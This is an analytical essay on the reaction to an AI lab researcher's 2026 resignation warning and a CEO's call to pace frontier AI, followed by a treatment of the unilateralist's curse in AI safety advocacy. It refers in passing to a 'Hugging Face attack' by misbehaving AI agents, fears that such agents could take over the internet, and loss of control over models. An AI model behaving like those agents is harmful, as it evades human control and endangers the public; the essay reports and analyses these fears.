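Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on Tuesday 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His thread drew more than 170 million views. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs'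 safety work too weak for the competitive pressure on it, rather than fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Coxon was hopeful about coordination, and thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible. But he thought preventing a global race might take a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* quotes his thread at length. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

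According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided on his own to leave the industry and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. If so, the advice came too late to affect whether he left, but it could still have affected what he said in public and when.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

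1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

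Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps depended on competitors and governments. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believed that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

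Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of three rival labs replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

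The essay came four days later and made much the same diagnosis as Coxon, but it may not have been a reply to him. Amodei did not mention him, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon probably did more to give the essay a large audience than to change the lab leaders' opinions.

### The response in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". But he also said the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. In posts on Monday 14 September, quoted in NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president.

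Chinese officials and state media were also dismissive. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reports. The state newspaper China Daily called the labs' announcements "a coordinated play" to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. This suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and argued that a wider American lead would leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China Daily still supported a planned dialogue on AI safety between the two countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

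That dialogue went ahead, at least in name. After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced it along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a government task force on AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first meeting, commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation concerned hacking incidents and loss of control over models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

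All of this became public after the calls, but the calls did not cause all of it:

| Government action | Timing | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Began in the summer, according to CBS News | Mainly the hacking incidents |
| Dialogue between the US and China | Announced after the September summit | Mainly existing diplomacy, since Trump had invited Xi months earlier |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI | Autumn | The Hugging Face attack, with extra urgency from the calls |
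| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October | Unclear, because the incidents, the calls and the coming election all pushed the same way |

Trump's own position did not move steadily in either direction. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The guardrails remark was milder than the "hoax" posts but close to what he had said on 13 September, before those posts, so the task force is better evidence that his government took the subject more seriously.

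### Whether the warnings sped up the race

By early December, no government or company was known to have started or enlarged an AI project because of the warnings, which would be the clearest sign that they had sped up the race. Trump's talk of winning, though it sounds like a response to the essay, fits the policy of AI dominance he had made official twenty months earlier. The first tasks of the "Super Intelligence Force" concerned risk, although its name might suggest a plan to build superintelligence.

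The Chinese government's reaction is more worrying. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model, and warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten China's social order. Fear of a rival's weapon is the kind most likely to speed up a race. But Chen was writing about models that already existed, so he would have had much the same reason for alarm without Amodei's essay.

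The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a formal model of a race between two countries to the essay. The model has four quantities: the gap in capability, the advantage the winner gains, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether that advantage exists. Depending on these quantities, the two countries may both pause or both race. They may also both prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other country rushes to catch up.

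According to the article, Amodei assumes this last case and tries to address it by restricting China's chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it more afraid. Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The model also implies that "whoever wins AI wins" is a harmful belief, because the more the winner stands to gain, the harder it is to find an agreement that both sides prefer to racing. This is a fair criticism of the essay's emphasis, although a simple model cannot show how Chinese leaders read the essay.

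The warnings might also have helped the labs raise money, since a product powerful enough to be dangerous may look like a good investment. Anthropic's valuation gives little support to this idea. In September the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 trillion (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026), and it went public on 19 November at about $1.5 trillion (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Many other things affect a valuation, so this does not prove that the warnings put investors off, but they did not obviously cause a rush to invest.

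On the evidence so far, the warnings had little or no effect on the speed of the race. But three months is a short time, and a government that secretly expanded its programme in September would not have disclosed it by December.

### What the labs changed

Amodei's first step produced the quickest result, with Anthropic and OpenAI both agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Few of the other September proposals came with a promise that anyone could check. By December the results were disappointing. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises both commitments but says the labs have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

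Even full access might not change much. Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), an academic who studies the technology industry, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry can restrain itself.

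Critics also questioned whether the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Given these links, an evaluator that the government chose and paid would persuade more people. But the links do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to the industry.

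In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research was exempt. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

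Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they had not seen the original schedule. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Meanwhile, it kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming ten days after the first essay and two more in November, shortly before the company went public. The article still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned it in its filings for the share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

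The delay is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence that the September calls worked. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, long before Coxon resigned, and Amodei said this had probably lost it a significant part of its lead. Delaying a release is different from delaying training, but the Mythos decision shows that the company would sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety without a public campaign. The planned waits before using new models for AI research are more clearly connected to Amodei's September argument about recursive self-improvement.

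The labs made even less progress on the second step. They had publicly agreed that a slower pace was desirable, but by early December they had not announced a common limit. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, people would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies. But a lab that slowed down alone could fall behind its competitors, and labs that slowed down together would run into the antitrust problems described earlier. Even a sincere lab therefore had reasons not to slow down, and Sacks's test would have made it look dishonest.

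Careless labs have not overtaken careful ones, mainly because nobody slowed down much. The September calls produced some outside scrutiny and a modest delay at one company, but no agreement that could reduce or increase the danger.

### The campaign against safety advocates

In the days after Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X attacked people who warn about AI, calling them a cult, linking them to left-wing politics or accusing them of working for the big labs. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine existed before 8 September and rose sharply after it.

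Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. The organizations included Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund it. Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors, was also involved. But some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and saw talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies.

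The evidence of paid campaigning before September is stronger. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* also links the network to two accounts that appeared to be enemies. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other posed as a man who had quit his job to warn about AI, and it posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If the connection is right, someone on the industry's side was impersonating the kind of extremist who does the most damage to moderate campaigners.

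This supports the view that industry groups organised part of the backlash, but not that they manufactured all of it. Johnston works for the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, and he looked specifically for accounts promoting the attacks. His data can show which of those accounts were loudest, but not what share of all criticism came from the industry. A tie to a company also does not prove that the company paid for a post. Many Americans sincerely distrust billionaires who ask for regulation of their own products.

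### Whether new support outweighed the opposition

David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week of September as in the previous year. In his polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

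Members of Congress also started asking for advice. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn, a meeting he had planned with one representative drew about six, who asked questions such as how much time was left. One observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI reported that every senator present wanted both new legislation and stricter liability for developers, though they disagreed about how far to go. Senators who attend such a hearing are not typical of Congress, but the agreement between the parties is notable given the fears of partisanship in 2025.

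The sharpest rise in concern came just after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay, when people had already known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks, so the two men very likely caused much of that rise. They probably could not have done so without the attack, because earlier resignations with similar warnings had attracted far less attention. The attack gave people a concrete example, and Coxon told them what insiders thought it meant. Anger about data centres had also made many voters distrustful of AI companies.

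Political money is less useful as evidence. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour regulation announced several million dollars in new donations and spending in October. But Coxon resigned more than two-thirds of the way through that quarter, so his warning cannot explain most of the period without donations. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had changed tactics in response to opposition from both parties, and the midterm results described earlier suggest that the opposition was real.

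Some people think the advocates went too far. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Coxon's mention of the end of the decade could also become a false alarm of the kind described earlier. The essay also made METR, previously a little-known technical organisation, a target, and attacks on it may make its future findings easier to dismiss. Some safety advocates had feared this kind of trouble. According to Sun, the movement's more technocratic members had hesitated to work with Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and were unsure whether a mass movement would help or do damage.

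Mowshowitz sees the same weeks as a "preference cascade", in which people who privately hold an opinion start to express it once others do. He argues that lab employees face cultural pressure not to discuss extinction in public, and that some have to resign before they can speak. Coxon similarly said he was only repeating in public what researchers say in private. Lab leaders had already signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, but this time ordinary employees spoke about it in plain language and a very large audience believed them.

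The evidence favours Mowshowitz's account over the charge that advocates overreached. The White House and industry groups already opposed regulation before September, and much of the apparently new opposition came from them. The new support among voters and legislators was larger than the new opposition, and it came from both parties. But Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December, and Trump can veto any bill it passes. The added support will do little for the advocates if it fades before a law is enacted.

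### Coxon's advisers and the charge of a plot

Two days after Coxon resigned, Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) questioned whether he had acted independently. Three prominent AI safety advocates had reposted his thread within 15 minutes, although his account had almost no history. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation set up by Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety work and an investor in Anthropic. An employee of Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz also funds, was the 14th person to repost the thread.

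Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a strongly partisan newsletter, added that the *Wall Street Journal* had published its interview with Coxon about 18 minutes before he posted anything. It also traced grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, to some of the groups that had spread Coxon's message. It acknowledged that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

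Later, the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email seeking to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The report damaged Coxon because, when Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he had answered "Not at all". He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, but most viewers would have taken it to include help with publicity.

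All this is good evidence that Coxon planned the announcement and had help with it, but poor evidence that Anthropic or a donor planned it for him. Newspapers routinely prepare such stories in advance, and people whom Coxon had asked for advice would naturally have been watching for his post. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) makes a much more plausible charge than a corporate plot. He accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but thinks Coxon followed an organised movement's methods for getting press coverage.

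Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the broader claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the fear predates the companies' profits. Whether a particular policy proposed by a company is self-interested is a separate question.

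Coxon did part of what cautious people advise by consulting others who knew the subject before making a very public announcement. Critics then used those conversations as evidence of a conspiracy. They could do the same to almost anyone in AI safety who asks for advice, because the field is small and a few donors fund much of it. Coxon could have weakened the charge by saying from the start who had advised him and who was handling the press. If he had consulted nobody, his critics would have had less to cite, but he would have relied on his judgement alone for a message that got more than 100 million views in a day.

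## The unilateralist's curse: why well-meaning people act too often

Any of the lab employees who endorsed pacing in July 2026 could have resigned with a public warning, as Coxon did in September. If such a warning would do more harm than good, most of them might realise this and keep quiet, but it would still go out if just one of them misjudged it. The decision therefore rests with whoever is most optimistic about the warning's effects, and in a larger group that person's estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

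*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It arises in a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can take or block an action that affects everyone, whatever the others think. The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or unusually foolish. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

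### Five groups and a harmful campaign

Imagine several groups considering the same campaign. Its true value to the common good is V, which none of them knows. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the other groups' errors, and a group launches the campaign if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. A group holds back if its error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). All N groups hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one of them launches is

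1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose there are five groups and the campaign is harmful, with V = −1. The errors follow a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of mistaking the campaign for a good one. All five get it right only 42% of the time, so at least one group launches the campaign 58% of the time. If the groups took a majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the campaign would go ahead only 3% of the time.

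With ten groups acting alone, the chance of a launch rises to 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. By contrast, the 18th-century Condorcet jury theorem implies that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. When any group can act alone, the highest estimate decides and the other groups' judgments go unused.

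The same formula gives the chance that a campaign goes ahead for other true values and other rules:

| True value of the campaign | Any one group can launch it | Majority vote of five | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| −1 | 58% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 17% | 0.3% |
| +0.5 | 99.7% | 83% | 16% |
| +1 | over 99.9% | 97% | 42% |
| +2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 89% |

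When groups act alone, the expected loss from a campaign (its harm multiplied by the probability that it goes ahead) is 0.42 for a campaign with a value of −0.5, 0.58 at −1 and 0.22 at −2. Slightly harmful campaigns nearly always go ahead but do little damage, while very harmful ones are rarely mistaken for good ones. The expected loss is highest when the harm is about the size of a typical error in judging it. People may make larger errors about the politics of AI, in which case much more harmful campaigns can go ahead.

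### When anyone can stop a good campaign

The last column of the table shows the same problem in reverse. If any of the five groups can veto a campaign worth +1, the most pessimistic group decides. Each group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the campaign harmful, so together they block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed one condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. Some vetoes serve a country's own interests, but others may come from an honest disagreement about what would help.

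If every lab agrees to slow down only if all the others do, each lab has a veto over the slowdown. An informal rule that nobody should campaign while any respected colleague objects gives each of those colleagues a similar veto. The "quasi-taboo" that Grace described in 2022 may have worked partly in this way. In the model, such a rule would prevent nearly every harmful campaign, but it would also block 84% of those worth +0.5.

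The curse applies to stopping a plan as well as launching one, so it isn't a general argument for caution. A campaigner who can launch a plan over everyone's objections should be more reluctant to do so, and a critic who can stop the plan with one call to its funder should be more reluctant to make that call.

### Why it is bad news to be the only one

Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field, the winner is usually the one that overestimated the oil the most, so it tends to pay too much. A careful bidder asks what the field would be worth if every rival had made a lower estimate, and reduces its bid, which is called bid shading.

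A campaigner who can't talk to the other groups can reason in the same way. If another group is going to launch the campaign anyway, the campaigner's own decision changes nothing. It matters only if everybody else holds back, and in that case the others probably think less of the plan. The campaigner should therefore estimate its value on the assumption that they have all held back. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the article, express this with Bayes' theorem, where "win" means being the person whose decision counts:

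P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win)

They then work out how much higher the bar should be. Suppose the true values of possible campaigns follow a standard normal distribution centred on zero, so good and bad campaigns are equally common, and the errors in people's estimates follow the same distribution. Everyone knows this and acts only if their estimate exceeds a shared threshold. The best threshold is 0 for one person deciding alone, 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

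To see where 0.54 comes from, suppose someone estimates that a campaign is worth 0.54. On its own, the estimate suggests a true value of about 0.27, because half of the variation in estimates is noise. But the decision matters only if the second person's estimate was below 0.54, and accounting for that lowers the expected value to zero.

The higher threshold blocks few good campaigns. If four people use a threshold of 1 instead of 0, the chance that one of them launches a campaign worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that one of them launches a campaign worth +1 is still 94%, because any of the four can judge it to be above the threshold. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proved that if identical people who cannot communicate all follow their best shared rule, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it.

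People adjust too little for what others' decisions tell them. In laboratory experiments from 1994, buyers made offers to sellers who knew what an object was worth, so a seller's acceptance could be bad news about the object. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), buyers offered 3.78 on average where fully rational buyers would have offered about 3.00. In a version that required no adjustment, they offered 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. In a third version, they should have adjusted upwards, to about 1.00, but they offered 0.74.

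*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the curse with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious, but usually not enough to stop them from acting too often. This caution had more effect when few people could act and participants knew the stakes were high.

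Scenarios and games leave out much of what real campaigners face, such as praise from allies or the loss of a job. Still, the experiments suggest that fear of blame restrains people least when many of them can act, and thousands of people can speak publicly about AI.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in a unilateralist situation should act alone, or block an action alone, less often than their own judgement suggests, by just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

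The most direct remedy is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasons. Where possible, this helps most, but a group may not know who else is considering the same plan. If the plan is to publish something dangerous, describing it to others may itself do the harm. People can also still disagree after sharing everything. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann rules this out for ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions, but real people start from different beliefs.

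The second way is to adjust one's own belief, as in the threshold calculation. This works without communication, but one must guess how many other people could act and how reliable they are. Few campaigners could do that calculation, and the value of a real campaign is hard to express as a single number.

The third way is to defer to the group only in action. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Members keep their own opinions but let an agreed procedure decide. Even an arbitrary procedure helps. If only the tallest person may decide, a campaign worth −1 goes ahead 16% of the time instead of 58%, although nobody's judgement has improved. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more sensible rules:

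- Follow existing laws or customs that already prevent people from acting alone.
- Hold a majority vote among those who could act, and respect the result.
- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if you think a majority would agree.

Scientists have used informal procedures of this kind. In 1974, American biologists suspended some genetic research until they could discuss its safety. Later, after two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and take outside advice. The imagined vote is the weakest of the three rules because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains anyone who knows they are unusually optimistic.

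Deciding who should vote is harder. People who think mass campaigns about AI are a mistake are unlikely to found groups that run them, so a vote among such groups would leave out many sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this distortion, and also note that the people an action affects may deserve a vote, which for AI risk would mean everyone. A public poll could show whether people want AI companies to slow down, but it could hardly show whether a particular campaign would alienate the legislators needed to make them do so.

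### How well the model fits advocacy

In the model, one group can cause the whole effect, but advocacy seldom works like that because a campaign needs journalists to cover it and an audience to care. If two of the five groups had to join in before a campaign worth −1 had any effect, the chance of the mistake would fall from 58% to 18%. If three had to join, it would be 3%, the same as under a majority vote. But needing a few partners gives little protection in a large field. With twenty groups, the chance that at least two make the mistake is 85%.

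The model also assumes that errors are independent. But people who work on AI risk read the same writers, share donors and often know one another, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a vote within the group less useful as a remedy. If half the variance in each group's error comes from something all five groups share, such as an influential essay, the chance that at least one launches a campaign worth −1 falls from 58% to about 41%, and the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to about 11%.

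Finally, the model assumes that the campaign's value is the same whoever runs it. The philosopher Bradford Saad argues in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* that groups with poor judgement will launch bad plans more often and carry them out worse. People who tolerate more risk are more likely to go first, and people tend to overrate their own ideas. These effects make the curse more damaging than the model suggests.

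Differences between groups can also make the curse less relevant. A trade union might succeed with a campaign about AI and jobs that would seem insincere coming from a research institute with a wealthy donor. If the institute has decided against it, the union learns only that the campaign was wrong for the institute.

How far the curse applies therefore depends on the kind of action:

| | Mass media campaign | Private letter to a legislator | Leak of secret information |
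|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person or group cause the effect alone? | Sometimes, if the media and public respond | Rarely | Yes |
| Can somebody correct a mistake? | Partly, but the correction may not reach everyone | Usually | No |
| How strongly does the curse apply? | Moderately, and more for extreme acts | Weakly | Strongly, if those who could leak share the same goals |

A single private letter can achieve something. A comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post about PauseAI, mentions a volunteer in Tasmania whose one letter to an MP led to the offer of a meeting. But changing a legislature takes many such contacts. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and won the support of 112. If one letter is clumsy, only its recipient sees it, and somebody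 can apologise to them. A reckless letter could do more damage if it went to the only legislator willing to sponsor a bill, but that is unusual.

The effect of a media campaign is harder to contain. Most groups that want national attention don't get it, so many of their bad ideas do little harm to their colleagues. Extreme acts, however, attract coverage on their own. The alleged threat that made OpenAI lock down its offices came from one man, but as Transformer noted at the time, it raised questions about building an activist movement for AI safety at all.

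A leak fits the model best. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, though they accepted that publishing might help other countries build the bomb. Once readers had the information, it could not be taken back. An employee who publishes a lab's method for training more capable models would be in much the same position. An employee who reveals that the lab has hidden failed safety tests could not take that back either, but rival developers would learn far less from it.

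### A test on advocacy for digital minds

Saad applies the model to ten hypothetical organisations that want to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems that deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Each organisation judges difficult plans correctly 90% of the time. They have to decide whether to make digital minds an issue in national politics now or wait until the science is better. Waiting would probably produce better laws, though perhaps too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Nine organisations correctly decide to wait, but the tenth goes ahead and makes the issue political.

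With these invented numbers, all ten organisations are right only about 35% of the time. Saad supposes that if each organisation searched its own plan for flaws, its error rate would fall from 10% to 7%, and that criticism from other organisations would reduce it to 3%. The chance that all ten are right would then be about 74%. Even with that criticism, at least one organisation would make the mistake in about one case in four, so better judgement alone doesn't remove the curse.

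Groups could also bargain. Suppose one group wants to start a protest movement for AI rights, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would ruin its own. If both groups would rather do quiet technical work than have both campaigns go ahead, they can agree to drop them.

Saad also extends the curse to timing. If several groups plan to speak publicly when the moment is right, the first to speak is probably the one that most underestimated how long to wait. A group that expects to be first should therefore wait somewhat longer than seems best. Waiting makes sense for advocacy about digital minds if a few more years of science would lead to better laws. It is riskier for people who expect dangerous AI soon, because their warning could come too late to help. Also, if every group waited for another to go first, none would speak.

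### Rational people and the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the basic model assumes people follow their own estimates without considering anyone else's. Suppose any of fifteen scientists could publish a discovery they have made. The discovery is equally likely to be helpful or harmful on balance, publishing a harmful discovery is as bad as withholding a helpful one, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If the others simply followed their own impressions, a scientist who favoured publishing would realise that their choice mattered only if all fourteen others had a bad impression of the discovery. In that case it would almost certainly be harmful, so a rational scientist would not publish.

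But if everybody reasoned like this, nobody would publish, and their silence would say nothing about their impressions. A scientist with a good impression should then publish after all. The reasoning settles down only when each scientist with a good impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. The results, calculated from the essay's model, are better than naive action but still poor:

| How the fifteen decide | Chance of publishing a harmful discovery | Chance of suppressing a helpful one |
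|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | under 0.1% |
| Each with a good impression publishes 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Clever reasoning in isolation thus does slightly worse on average than letting one scientist decide, and far worse than a vote. Contrary to popular belief, the curse therefore does not doom every large group of altruists, but this result strengthens the case for talking to the others. The essay cites research that found companies bidding in federal auctions adjust impressively well for the winner's curse. Those companies bid for money and can learn from their losses. Campaigners rarely find out whether they did harm, so their behaviour is probably closer to what Lewis and colleagues observed.

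### Institutions that already correct mistakes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere. Suppose a researcher uses a computer program to find a molecule that might treat malaria, and the program also predicts possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on for testing, because many later stages exist to find such problems. A market economy also depends on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, namely for small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies; future AI falls into all three categories.

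The unilateralist's curse is a better argument for restraint in building AI than for restraint in warning about it. If several labs can each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic lab decides for everyone, and it may be impossible to undo the result. A campaign, however, has to get past editors, opponents and legislators, who reject many bad ideas. This screening works well on a badly drafted bill, which can die in committee, but badly on a sensational claim, which editors may choose because it is sensational.

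### Ellsberg and the case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues raise a difficult case against their own principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American position was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet, which now seems the worse outcome.

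They offer three replies. People may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, so acting alone may look better than it is. Ellsberg could also have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. Lastly, people in the past may have been far too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse would have done some good by making them bolder.

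The first reply is plausible, but nobody has counted the failures. The second defends Ellsberg but weakens the principle, because anyone who may choose the voters can usually find a majority. The third is the most useful because it makes the principle depend on how much pressure to conform already exists. That pressure was strong among people who worried about extinction from AI before 2023, and urging them to conform more could have done harm. It has probably been weaker since the mass campaigns began, at least outside the labs.

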